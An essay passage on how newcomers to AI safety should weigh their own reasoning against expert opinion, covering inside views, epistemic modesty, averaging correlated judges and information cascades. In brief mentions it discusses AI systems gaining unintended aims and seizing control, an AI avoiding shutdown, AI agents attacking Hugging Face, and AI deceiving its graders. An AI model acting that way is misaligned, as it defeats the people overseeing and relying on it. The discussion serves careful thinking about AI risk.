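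The argument from research quality applies more widely, at least among researchers. They make many small decisions every day that no adviser can make for them. Nanda's *My Research Process* (2025) calls the judgement these decisions require "research taste". It includes a sense of which experiments will teach the most, when to abandon a line of work, and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a distraction. An inside view provides much of this, because a researcher who knows why the work is supposed to matter can tell which details are important. Nanda adds that taste does not guarantee useful work. Pure mathematicians also need it, and people in AI safety can do good research that does not reduce the risk.

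Nanda shows how this reason differs from wanting true beliefs by imagining a world with ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer with no way to choose between them should give each view a 10 per cent chance of being right. Yet Nanda thinks the newcomer should pick one researcher at random, adopt all of that person's views and work on their agenda, even if only one of the ten is correct.

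Picking one agenda is better than splitting time equally among all ten because research takes time to learn. Suppose the newcomer has 40 months. If no preparation were needed, splitting would guarantee four months on the correct agenda, and picking one would give a 10 per cent chance of 40 months, which also averages four. But if each agenda needs three months of preparation before any useful work, splitting leaves one useful month on the correct agenda, while picking one gives a 10 per cent chance of 37 useful months, or 3.7 on average.

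The field also benefits if newcomers choose research agendas at random. If ten of them do so independently, the chance that at least one picks the correct agenda is about 65 per cent. If they all follow the most famous researcher, and fame doesn't predict who is right, the chance is 10 per cent.

But the example supports going deep more than it supports thinking independently, since the newcomer takes a complete set of views from someone else. Nanda did much the same at Anthropic, where one of his top priorities was to absorb as many of his mentor Chris Olah's conceptual frameworks as possible. He thinks a research mentor's main job is to lend these frameworks to a beginner, who gradually adds to them. While working as if the chosen researcher were right, the newcomer should also remember that there is a 90 per cent chance the researcher is wrong.

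### Marking what you haven't proved

Nobody can check every step, so it helps to know which ones you have skipped. Shlegeris explains this by contrasting a proof, which deals with all the awkward details, with a proof sketch, which only indicates the kind of reason why something might be true.

Shlegeris first argued for AI safety on the grounds that superintelligence would be a big deal and nobody knew how to choose a good goal for it, so it might be valuable to find out. He later saw that this sketch of an argument left out at least three objections. AI might become powerful gradually, giving people time to react. Some other drastic technology might arrive first. And it might be very hard to do useful technical work before knowing more about the technology behind AGI. He thinks all three have good answers, and ten years later he was still convinced. But he thinks he was wrong to believe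 he had the whole argument. Someone who makes that mistake may repeat the argument where it doesn't apply, or fail to recognise a fatal objection when they hear one.

As a remedy, Shlegeris recommends treating beliefs about how to do good like unfinished proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs line by line. Users can write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved, and Lean accepts that step for the time being and checks the rest. A mathematician might start with a single "sorry" for the entire theorem, break it into three smaller ones, and go on until none are left.

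Suppose a physics teacher is thinking of moving into AI safety and writes out the argument for it. The teacher relies on Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, for when AGI might arrive. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045.

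| Step | What the teacher has to support it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There is an even chance of AGI by 2034 | The estimate in *My AI Opinions* | Sorry |
| 2. Training could give an AI aims that nobody intended | An argument the teacher can repeat: training rewards behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour | Argued |
| 3. Methods that work on today's AI won't be enough | Valentine thinks so | Sorry |
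| 4. An AI with unintended aims could take control for good | A memory of how Yudkowsky and Soares's book ends, but not of how it gets there | Sorry |
| 5. More people working on the problem would lower the risk | Nanda told 80,000 Hours that there is useful work to do | Sorry |
| 6. The teacher would do more good there than in a classroom | Knowledge of their own abilities, and no experience of the new job | Untested |

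Four of the six steps depend on trusting what someone else says. The teacher can still believe them, but now knows what news to look out for. For example, if Alexander moved his dates back ten years, only the first step would change.

The teacher can then replace a large "sorry" with smaller ones, which Nanda calls zooming in. Alexander's reasons for the first step include a graph from the testing organisation METR, which tracks how long a task AI can complete. By studying the graph, the teacher can split the step into two claims, that the trend will continue and that METR's tasks are enough like real jobs. Zooming in can also reveal a disagreement between the people whose steps the teacher has borrowed. Valentine thinks AI will probably outperform top experts within three years. That is a higher standard than Alexander's, and Alexander expects much slower progress.

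*Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, a set of slides that matches Nanda's posts, gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps hold. If the teacher gives each of the first four steps a 70 per cent chance, the chance that all four hold is 24 per cent. But that is the probability of only one route to catastrophe. If step three were false, people could still use obedient AI to seize power. Shlegeris therefore prefers to weigh many separate arguments about real life, and to let his larger beliefs shift gradually as he changes his mind about each.

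Professionals have gaps in their thinking too. Shlegeris once asked an AI safety researcher how a project would make powerful AI easier to align if it went as well as possible, and the researcher hadn't really thought about it.

### Learning from people who know more

Paraphrasing is the method Nanda recommends most warmly. He asks researchers why, concretely, their work reduces existential risk, then summarises the answer in his own words and asks what he has got wrong. Experts find it easier to correct a bad summary than to give a good lecture, and having to summarise exposes the listener's confusion. The teacher might ask about step three and reply, "So today's methods will fail because companies won't try hard enough?" A researcher might answer that the main problem is instead that people can't reliably grade work beyond their understanding. The teacher keeps revising the summary until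 the researcher has nothing left to correct. Someone who finds this hard to do during the conversation can write it up afterwards and send it to the researcher for comments.

A newcomer can also ask what would change the expert's mind. The answer may reveal a crux, a claim the expert would have to stop believing before they worked on something else. Some researchers chose their topic because they think it matters most, and others because they enjoy it or are good at it. Nanda says these reasons call for completely different conversations. A newcomer who mistakes enjoyment for a strategic judgement will draw the wrong conclusion about what matters, even if the expert answers honestly.

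Nanda also separates understanding a view from evaluating it, because people who try to do both at once tend to nod along with familiar ideas and dismiss strange ones. When they start evaluating, he wants them to ask about anything that looks wrong, however stupid the question seems. About 90 per cent of the time the expert will be right and the questioner will learn something, and the other 10 per cent of the time the expert will have missed something. Shlegeris suggests listening to speakers to "scrap them for parts", which means judging individual points on their merits rather than trying to learn everything the speaker believes.

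For people working alone, Nanda suggests opening a blank document, setting a timer for an hour, and writing out the case for AI safety being the most important problem to work on. Anyone who runs out of ideas can go back over whatever seems confusing or dubious and write down every counter-argument they can think of. The slides' examples of counter-arguments are that companies have no economic incentive to build a dangerous system, that smaller accidents will give warning, that alignment will be easy, and that AGI won't be an agent that wants things. The argument about agents looks much weaker now that companies sell them and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face in July. The argument about smaller accidents looks stronger than it did, although a warning helps only if people act on it.

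Newcomers without access to experts can practise with a language model. Nanda told Wiblin that people use these tools too passively. They ask for a summary of a paper, which makes it very hard to tell whether they have understood it. He prefers to summarise the paper himself and have the model point out what he missed, or to have it test his comprehension with questions. Because models flatter their users, he sometimes pretends that an annoying stranger wrote the text and asks for a brutal response. A model works well for checking whether a summary matches a paper, but it is less help in deciding whether the paper is right, because its knowledge of AI risk comes partly from the same writers the newcomer is trying to assess.

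Nanda also advises, "Don't be a monk." He thinks people form views by doing things, such as spending ten hours on a small research project, writing it up and hearing what others think is wrong with it. Thinking about strategy might take 10 per cent of a person's time in the long run, and more before a large career decision. Rohin Shah, a leader of safety research at Google DeepMind, had the opposite experience. He spent months more or less shut in a room thinking about safety, while reading widely and talking to other graduate students, and found that trying to contribute had mostly been irrelevant to forming an overall view. Nobody can run experiments on AGI, so the only way to practise thinking about the whole problem is to think about it.

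They are probably both right, about different things. Someone can learn a lot about interpretability by running experiments, but very little about whether governments can agree on a treaty. Nanda conceded that his advice may not apply to everyone, because he finds long periods alone exhausting.

### What it can cost

Nanda's search for an inside view nearly kept him out of AI safety. As a student, he thought that before he graduated he had to work out for himself whether AI risk was real and which research was best. He felt it was shameful to work on something because smart people endorsed it. But smart people disagreed, so he thought he would have to solve a problem that most of them must be getting wrong. A job in finance, which he already knew he would enjoy, was the easy alternative.

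Nanda got unstuck by lowering the stakes, without having answered the question. He took a year out and did three safety internships, knowing he could still go into finance afterwards. During that time, a researcher at OpenAI told him that he too had started without clear views and had formed them gradually through the work. Nanda has since guessed that perhaps 40 per cent of people who try to build inside views have an unhealthy relationship with the task, though he warned that the people who write to him about it aren't a representative sample.

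A data scientist in Finland with much more technical experience tried for longer and still couldn't form a view. She had a master's degree in computer science, had worked with machine learning for several years, and helped to run the country's effective altruism group. For a long time she avoided the subject, telling people first that she didn't know enough about it, then that she wasn't talented enough to work on it, and then that pandemics seemed a more realistic danger. That last excuse stopped working when she noticed that she found catastrophes likely only in fields she knew nothing about.

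In 2021 she decided to read until she understood why others were so worried. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made her take the risk less seriously, partly because of a passage about AI built by aliens elsewhere in the multiverse. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* seemed much more credible, but didn't convince her either. She then joined a course on AGI safety and looked for participants who had known machine learning before they started worrying about AI. She found three, and all said *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply. When she asked her friends what had persuaded them, most said they had always thought AI was important and had started reading for that reason. This is a tiny sample, as she says, but it suggests that reading may do less to form people's views than the standard advice assumes.

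She also realized that she had a large personal stake in the answer. If the danger was real, nearly everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong, and if it wasn't, the movement she loved had made an enormous mistake and she might have to leave it. In discussions she had begun to act more confident and agreeable than she was, and when she appeared to change her mind, her actual beliefs stayed the same. Her friends assured her that they would still be her friends if she never reached a conclusion. By 2022 she could explain why some easy solutions to alignment would fail, but she still had no overall opinion.

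Her attempt still did some good. She had objected to a passage in the course that described an AI as learning to "deceive" the people grading it, when she thought they had simply misjudged what they saw. The course's designer agreed that the wording was ambiguous and replaced it with a more careful description. The community's reasoning improved because someone who hadn't managed to form a view was honest about what confused her. Nanda's 5 per cent may be too low for people with expertise that the field lacks.

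### Who needs an inside view

Shah's main objection to Nanda's later post was that it focused on truth. Shah argued that whether experts are more often right hardly matters for researchers, because a researcher's job is to add to what people know, and that requires a detailed model.

In Shah's example, Bob wants to enter the field and asks Alice, an expert, what to work on. Alice has a detailed picture of the dangers and of some possible solutions, but she has to reduce it to one phrase, "robustness of neural networks". If Bob starts work on robustness straight away, he will probably improve a kind that Alice didn't have in mind. Shah gives him perhaps a 1 per cent chance of making valuable progress. Suppose Bob instead thinks the problem through himself and comes to favour impact regularisation, which tries to limit an AI's side effects. Alice is still more likely to be right about which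 topic matters more. But Bob now understands what he is doing and has perhaps a 50 per cent chance of making progress, so robustness would have to be 50 times as valuable to be the better choice for him.

The percentages are invented, and Shah accepts that a third option, in which Bob works on Alice's agenda with Alice as his mentor, might be better than both. Nanda took this route with Olah. Shah's argument is therefore strongest for people who will have to work without much supervision.

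Nanda agreed that he had undersold inside views for people who want to lead research. He had been writing partly for people in policy, operations and community building, who were also under pressure to form their own views. This surprised Shah, who had assumed that only researchers were pushed so hard to do so. Nanda tells people in other roles that they can explain their situation to someone smart they trust and do what that person thinks best, and that nobody should make them feel guilty about it. Shlegeris wants much the same culture. He worries about people being embarrassed to say they don't follow an argument, but also about them feeling foolish for trusting anyone.

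Shah still asks people who aren't researchers to understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to a question they haven't heard before. One test Shah has considered is whether they could describe an experiment, in enough detail for a programmer to build it today, in which an AI with some goal pursues something that would help with almost any goal, such as avoiding being switched off. The physics teacher would probably fail this test now, but an afternoon spent on step two might be enough to pass it. The teacher could then take a job in operations with every "sorry" still in place, but would have to remove the one in step three before choosing a research project without a mentor.

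## The case for relying on experts

In 2017 Gregory Lewis argued in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that it would usually be a mistake for the physics teacher to believe the conclusion just because they had managed to replace every "sorry" with an argument. On this modest view, the teacher's own conviction counts for no more than an equal's and for less than an expert's. The teacher should believe what an idealised consensus of experts implies, meaning one that gives better judges more weight and corrects for known biases.

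Lewis's opening example is a mother who plans to bet that Google's share price will fall. Her family could argue with her about Google. They could also tell her that she would be betting against hedge funds with better information, that most amateur traders make little money, and that everyone else in the family thinks it's a bad idea. These last three points are about how often people in her position are right, rather than about Google, and Lewis wants people to ask this about themselves on almost every subject.

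### Why equal judges should meet in the middle

Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They have told each other all their reasons for what they think one tree is, yet Adam still puts the chance that it is an oak at 80 per cent and Beatrice puts it at 40. A bystander who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either of them, so he should say 60 per cent. Over 10,000 such disagreements, he would do better by averaging their estimates each time than by leaning towards one of them. Like the bystander, Adam and Beatrice know that they are equally good at this, so Lewis thinks they should both say 60 per cent too.

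Lewis argues that Adam already took the shape of the leaves into account when he arrived at 80 per cent, so if he moves back up from 60 because they look so convincing, he counts them twice. When one judge is better than the other, both should settle nearer the better one's view. They should adopt it entirely when the other judge's view adds no information, as a sundial adds none for someone who can see an atomic clock.

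The argument depends on Adam knowing that Beatrice's judgment is as good as his. If they were identifying trees, they could check their answers with a botanist and count how often each was right, but nobody can do this with predictions of human extinction.

### Averaging and shared sources

Lewis's case gets stronger with more judges. When people guess how many sweets are in a jar, the average is usually more accurate than nearly all the individual guesses, because some people guess too high and others too low. Let s² be the variance of one person's error, roughly the square of the error's typical size. If n people make unrelated errors, the variance of their average's error is s²/n. With ten people this is 0.1s², so the average's typical error is about a third of one person's.

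But people who rely on the same sources tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this by the correlation between errors, r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same one. The variance for the average is then:

*s²(r + (1 − r)/n)*

The second term shrinks as more people join, but the first doesn't, because averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.55s², and the typical error is only about a quarter smaller than one person's. Averaging ten such judges, or even a thousand, is less accurate than averaging two independent ones.

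This also weakens the conclusion that your own view should count as one vote among many. If an eleventh judge is as accurate as each of those ten but makes mistakes unrelated to theirs, the best combined estimate gives that judge about 35 per cent of the weight, compared with 9 per cent if all eleven were independent. Few people entering AI safety can justify giving their own view the larger weight, because most have read the same essays as the researchers they compare themselves with. An arms control expert new to the field would have a better case for doing so.

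Lewis acknowledges that he gives little weight to the fact that most people believe in God, since they mostly didn't reach that belief independently. Agreement among safety researchers should be discounted for the same reason, given how closely connected they are.

### Disagreeing with the experts

Lewis's practical rule is to find the people most plausibly expert on a question, believe whatever they agree on, and have little confidence in any answer if they disagree. Many people make an exception for an argument that seems decisive. For example, a student in a first economics course can show that a minimum wage hurts the workers it is meant to help, because firms will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than that wage. Yet a poll of 38 American economists found them fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage reduces jobs for low-skilled workers. They have all taken the same course,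 so they presumably know something that the student doesn't.

Other people point to the experts' biases, and Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" Economists may have political biases, but so do amateurs, who also know less economics. Drug companies distort research, but even they find it easier to produce good evidence for a drug that works. People who think they have new evidence should show it to the experts and see whether that changes the experts' minds.

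Mavericks have sometimes been right. Lewis compares even the most admired contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bets pay off more often than chance but still mostly fail. He doesn't count the contrarians' successes and failures, so this is only his impression. The comparison also shows that an idea can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong, since venture capitalists can make money from bets that mostly fail. A donor could reasonably fund research on a danger that most experts dismiss, while accepting that the experts are probably right.

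Some critics say that modesty undermines itself. By Lewis's own account, most philosophers who study the subject, and most of his more intelligent friends, reject a view as strong as his, so a modest person should defer to them and be less modest. *Epistemic modesty*, a November 2017 blog post that reached the symmetry argument independently, raises a related problem. If you lower your confidence because your reasoning may be flawed, the reasoning you used to decide how far to lower it may also be flawed, and so on until you believe hardly anything. Lewis replies that many theories run into trouble when applied to themselves, and suggests being modest about everything except modesty, which he admits is inelegant. This exception also means that he trusts himself over the experts on one abstract and disputed question, which makes it harder to forbid others to do the same.

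Deference can also be slow. Anyone who waited for their peers to condemn slavery waited far too long. Lewis answers that modesty also protects people from waves of mistaken moral feeling, which he thinks are more common. Even if they are more common, one error as large as slavery could outweigh many smaller ones.

Lewis agrees that progress seems to require people who refuse to defer, because someone has to find out when the experts are wrong, but thinks these people can do the work without expecting to be right. The economist Scott Sumner, for example, argues for his own unorthodox theory, yet says that an economist who became dictator should follow the consensus policy. Lewis concedes that most people may find it psychologically impossible to spend their lives on an idea they expect to fail.

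### Habryka's reply

In 2018 Lewis discussed this with Oliver Habryka, who leads LessWrong, at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. They agreed that other people's opinions are evidence. But Habryka thought that anyone who applied Lewis's rule naively would do worse than most of the audience. He thought they would struggle to decide who the experts were, fail to notice when they had become experts themselves, and end up in a group where everyone copied each other.

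Habryka thinks that good methods of reasoning often matter more than knowledge of a subject. His main evidence is superforecasters, people who predict very accurately on many topics and have often out-predicted specialists in world politics. He would also trust a physicist who has watched only one building go up more with the next building than a builder who has put up many by copying whatever didn't fall down, because the physicist understands why an arch stands.

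Their test case was whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, as American intelligence agencies said before the 2003 invasion. If someone Habryka barely knew searched online for a while and concluded that it didn't, he would give that person perhaps a 20 or 30 per cent chance of being right. He would give more weight to a friend whose methods he knew. Lewis would give the search almost no weight, since thousands of people had spent far longer on the question. He argued that anyone who would ignore a stranger's two hours of searching should also ignore their own.

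The amateur would have been right, because inspectors later found no stockpiles. But Habryka picked the example knowing how it ended, so it can't show which policy works better overall. Lewis doubted that Habryka's friends reason well enough to make up for knowing less than professors, and asked how carefully Habryka had checked their record. People should ask the same of any community that prides itself on its reasoning, including the one that produced much of AI safety. Habryka himself wanted more people to bet on their beliefs, partly because the results would show who was overconfident.

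Habryka is more convincing about learning. A mathematics student who accepts a strange axiom just because mathematicians accept it probably won't become a great mathematician. A better student might insist that it can't be true, and argue until they see why others accept it. That student can look arrogant while learning very effectively. Lewis had no objection, as long as the student would still give the experts' answer if their life depended on being right. He complained that most people he meets would give their own answer instead.

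### When experts have little reason to be right

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, published in the same autumn as Lewis's essay, Yudkowsky tries to predict which experts will fail. In the first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he says he wouldn't try to predict a 5 per cent move in Microsoft's shares. Thousands of skilled people are looking for such opportunities, and whoever finds one gets rich and corrects the price in the process.

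The Bank of Japan, by contrast, created too little money for years and cost the country trillions of dollars, in Yudkowsky's view. Its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and outsiders could neither overrule them nor profit by correcting them, so the mistake could last. Someone who read a convincing criticism therefore had no strong reason to assume that the bank knew better. Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three kinds: the people deciding don't benefit from deciding well, some people know things that others don't, or everyone is stuck in a bad arrangement that nobody can improve by acting alone.

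Yudkowsky applies the same thinking to his own field, AI alignment. Hardly any academics worked on it before 2015, but that would suggest there was nothing useful to do only if academics had something to gain from doing it. An unfashionable subject offers little to a young researcher who needs a permanent job.

He also describes treating his wife's severe winter depression, which hadn't responded to the usual lightbox. He found no studies of much brighter light, so he spent about $600 and hung 130 bulbs in their home. Her symptoms mostly went away the first winter and partly the second, when she had fewer lights. One patient is weak evidence, but the test was cheap and they would soon have known if it had failed. Someone who changes career because they disagree with the experts on AI may never find out whether they were wrong.

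Commenters attacked the Japanese example. One pointed out that output per working-age adult grew by 1.4 per cent a year from 1992 to 2007, against 2 per cent in the United States, and that unemployment never rose above 5.6 per cent. Another noted that Yudkowsky had taken his criticism of the bank from economists with good records, and the chapter acknowledges that Nobel laureates had made it too. A modest person could have reached the same conclusion by trusting those economists over the bank. The example is weaker evidence that an amateur can beat all the experts than that some experts are more reliable than others.

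### Who the experts on AI risk are

Lewis admits that finding the right experts can be hard. If someone had asked in the early 1940s whether an enormously more powerful explosive was coming, experts on explosives would generally have said no, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Self-selection can also skew expert opinion. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion believe in God, perhaps because believers are more likely to choose the subject.

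Each group of experts on AI risk has either a gap in its knowledge or a possible source of bias. Machine-learning researchers understand how the systems work, but many have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety (Field 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Safety researchers know those ideas, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters have good records on short-term questions but often have no technical training. Company staff see the newest systems first but have a financial interest in them.

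Their answers differ widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a large 2023 survey of AI researchers with the audience at a Harvard event. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, polls a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and published its latest figures on catastrophe in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the forecast from Metaculus, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects the estimates of prominent individuals. The table also includes a February 2026 poll of 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety.

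| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same | Median 40–60% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Metaculus forecasters, March 2026 | AI causes extinction, or nearly, by 2100 | About 3% |
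| Experts on the institute's panel, 2026 | An AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | "Doom", loosely defined | 10–25% |
| Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks | The same | Under 0.01% |

Some of the spread comes from differences between the questions. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which the Metaculus figure leaves out. Much of the rest probably comes from who answered. The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about AI risk, and the safety leaders chose careers working on that risk.

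The groups also disagree about dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it comes this century. The safety leaders' median was 2033, under a different definition. Leaders of AI companies have said 2026 to 2029, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). It therefore matters little here whether a reader relies on experts or superforecasters, but relying on the people closest to the work instead makes the expected date more than a decade earlier.

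Track records help less than one would hope in deciding whom to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. But *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the institute, reports that participants underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters most of all.

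More recent events have also favoured people who expected fast progress. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the most bullish quarter of experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, while the least bullish quarter gave it 30 per cent. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* This is a reason to trust the bullish experts more about what AI will be able to do, but a much weaker reason to trust anyone about whether AI will kill people.

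Discussion has not brought the sides together either. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk discuss their differences, and neither side moved far. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* put the worried experts' estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and that of the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, at 0.12 per cent. Someone who wants a middle estimate must still choose how to average the two. The ordinary average is about 10 per cent. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which treats a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent as a large change and gives 1.7 per cent. Lewis says in a footnote that simple averaging doesn't quite work, but he has no agreed replacement.

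All these choices make it easy to pick the experts who give the answer you already wanted, as Lewis told Habryka. One precaution is to choose the experts, and how much weight to give each, before looking up their views. Another, which Lewis considers in his essay as a compromise, is to work out for yourself which questions matter and then defer on each one separately. The physics teacher could ask forecasters when AGI will arrive, machine-learning researchers whether training produces unintended aims, and security specialists whether an AI could seize control. The teacher would need to understand how the steps of the argument fit together, but not to settle each one.

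A modest reader of the table will probably put the risk somewhere between 2 and 25 per cent. That rules out LeCun's figure, and also Yudkowsky's, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives as over 95 per cent. The range is high enough to support most of the advice about careers and campaigning. It is less useful for deciding whether to back a dangerous measure, such as sabotaging a rival country's AI programme, because that could be justified if the risk is 25 per cent but reckless if it is 2 per cent.

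### Counting the same opinion twice

Modest people can distort the consensus they are trying to follow. In the earlier example, Adam says 80 per cent, and Beatrice moves from 40 to 60 after hearing him. Charlie then looks at the tree and privately thinks 40. He averages this with the 80 and 60 he hears and announces 60, but the average of the three original opinions is only 53. Charlie has counted Adam one and a half times, because half of Beatrice's new figure came from Adam.

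The error doesn't shrink as more people join. If everyone after Charlie also privately thinks 40 and follows the same procedure, everyone up to the hundredth person will announce 60, although the average of all hundred private opinions is just over 40. A newcomer would see 99 people agreeing on a figure that none of them reached by looking at the tree.

Lewis raises this problem, but Claire Zabel, in *Comment on 'In defence of epistemic modesty'* (2017), thought it essential and underemphasised. She rarely saw anyone outside the rationalist and effective altruism communities try to separate their inside view, based on what they can see for themselves, from the view they reach after hearing others. She thought it best for people to state both. If they give only one, she preferred the inside view, and she worried that calls for modesty would push people towards giving only the other. The inside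 view is therefore often more useful to share, even though it is less accurate. If Beatrice says "40 from what I can see, 60 now that I've heard Adam", Charlie can average her 40 with Adam's own estimate without counting Adam's opinion twice.

Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, turned this into a rule that people should report their own impression, labelled as such, but make decisions using their all-things-considered view. His own impression was that an unrecoverable dystopia might plausibly be more likely than extinction. Few people who had thought hard about such risks seemed to agree, so he gave the idea less weight when choosing his research and career, but kept mentioning it. The rule prevents the double counting if people follow it. It also answers much of the worry about progress, because people can argue for an unpopular idea without basing their careers on it.

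A commenter on *Independent impressions* argued that people should act on their own impressions as well as form them. If everyone acts on the same blended view, too many may work on the most popular theory. People who follow their own impressions will spread out roughly in line with the community's range of opinion, and the commenter thought they would also understand their work better and find it more motivating. Aird agreed about understanding and motivation, but replied that people's skills differ too much for this to work well. If Alice thinks one problem matters most but is much better suited to the problem Bob favours, and Bob is in the opposite position, both may do better by swapping. A community can also spread its efforts deliberately, but only if its members know what everyone else is working on, which newcomers seldom do.

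Other commenters doubted that people can keep the two views separate for long. After a year among colleagues who say 25 per cent, a newcomer's own impression may drift towards 25 without any new argument. The newcomer will then honestly report it as independent, and people's errors will become more correlated without anyone noticing. Aird's rule also doesn't specify whose opinions should go into the all-things-considered view. Two people could both follow it and base their decisions on estimates of 25 per cent and 3 per cent, because the first trusts the safety leaders and the second trusts Metaculus.

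## How much the field follows a few voices

Charlie mistakenly counted Adam's opinion twice, but even people who reason correctly can copy one another into a mistake. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In their model, people make the same decision one after another, and each sees what the earlier people chose but not why.

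### How a cascade forms

Suppose a line of people are deciding whether to work on AI risk. Either all of them should or none should, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each person studies the question alone and reaches the right answer two times in three. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Dana goes first, follows her own conclusion and joins the field. Ed sees this and knows that Dana's study favoured joining. If his own study did too, he joins. If it didn't, the two conclusions cancel out and he tosses a coin. If both Dana and Ed joined, Fay, who is third, should join even if her own study told her not to. Her conclusion would cancel Dana's, but Ed's choice would still be weak evidence for joining, because he was more likely to join if his study favoured it. Fay would have joined whatever her study concluded, so the fourth person learns nothing from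 her choice and joins for the same reason she did, as does everyone after that. This is called an information cascade. If Ed had stayed out, his choice would have cancelled Dana's and Fay would have been in Dana's original position.

Dana is right with probability 2/3. If she is, Ed also chooses correctly with probability 5/6, which is the 2/3 chance that his study is right plus half of the 1/3 chance that it is wrong. So both are right with probability 5/9. By the same method, both are wrong with probability 2/9, and they disagree with probability 2/9. A disagreement returns the next two people to the start, so the chance that the line eventually settles on the wrong answer is:

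*(2/9) ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7*

That is about 29 per cent, hardly better than the 33 per cent for one person studying alone, and it doesn't fall as more people join the line. If people instead wrote down their private conclusions and took a majority vote, three people would be wrong 26 per cent of the time, 11 people 12 per cent, and 101 people about three times in 10,000.

Someone watching a cascade should therefore be only 71 per cent sure that the crowd is right, however large it is. Cascades are also easy to break. If Fay and the fourth person both found reasons against joining, and said so, their evidence would outweigh Dana's and Ed's.

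People in AI safety publish long arguments and state probabilities, which reveal much more than a yes or no, so a pure cascade is unlikely on questions they debate in detail. Career decisions are closer to the model, because others can see who joined but seldom know how carefully those people looked into it first. The real situation is worse than the model in one respect, because a newcomer at an AI safety conference mostly meets people who joined, whereas Ed would have known if Dana had turned the field down.

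### Whom people say they follow

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (October 2022), Sam Clarke suspected that people were treating one another's forecasts of when AGI will arrive as independent opinions, when everything they knew came from perhaps the same ten people. Hearing similar dates everywhere could then convince them that the question was nearly settled. Clarke asked anyone who gives a date to say whom they are relying on and how. They might say, for example, that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into someone else's model, or that they don't know whom to trust.

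In 2018, one commenter tried to trace the source of such a belief. More than a dozen people said that AI was about to reach some milestone because smart people they trusted had told them so. A couple of those sources had also heard it from smart people, and the claim was traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The opinions all came from one person, although he was well placed to know and turned out to be right about a year later.

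Asking for reasons doesn't fully solve this. Another commenter warned that people who hear a technical argument for a date may think the argument persuaded them when they are mostly trusting the speaker, who also chose which facts to mention. A third described the opposite habit of reacting against people one doesn't respect. If a sceptic such as Gary Marcus says current methods can't lead to AGI, some listeners become more confident that those methods can.

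Clarke's post also advertised a survey that asked people whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reported the answers of 91 forum users. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who had written a long forecast based on estimates of how much computation the human brain performs. Each was given at least twice as often as any other answer. The next four were the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. Giving more points to first choices changed the order a little but not the overall picture.

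Clarke also grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments, so these five people offered fewer than five independent opinions.

The respondents chose to take part and may not resemble other forum users, let alone everyone who makes decisions based on timelines. They ranked the people they followed but didn't say how much weight they gave each one. They also had to decide for themselves how much checking a borrowed view needed before it counted as their own.

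More people named themselves than Clarke had expected, perhaps because it is "cool" to have an inside view. A commenter thought this could happen even in an anonymous survey, since people may not want to admit to themselves that they have no view of their own. Clarke also suspected that some of the less famous people on the list were following the more famous ones. Both effects would make the community look more independent than it was. But respondents also named a wider variety of people than Clarke had expected, which counts against the guess that everything came from ten people. The survey took place a month before ChatGPT's release, so it is a poor guide to whom newcomers follow in 2026.

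### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

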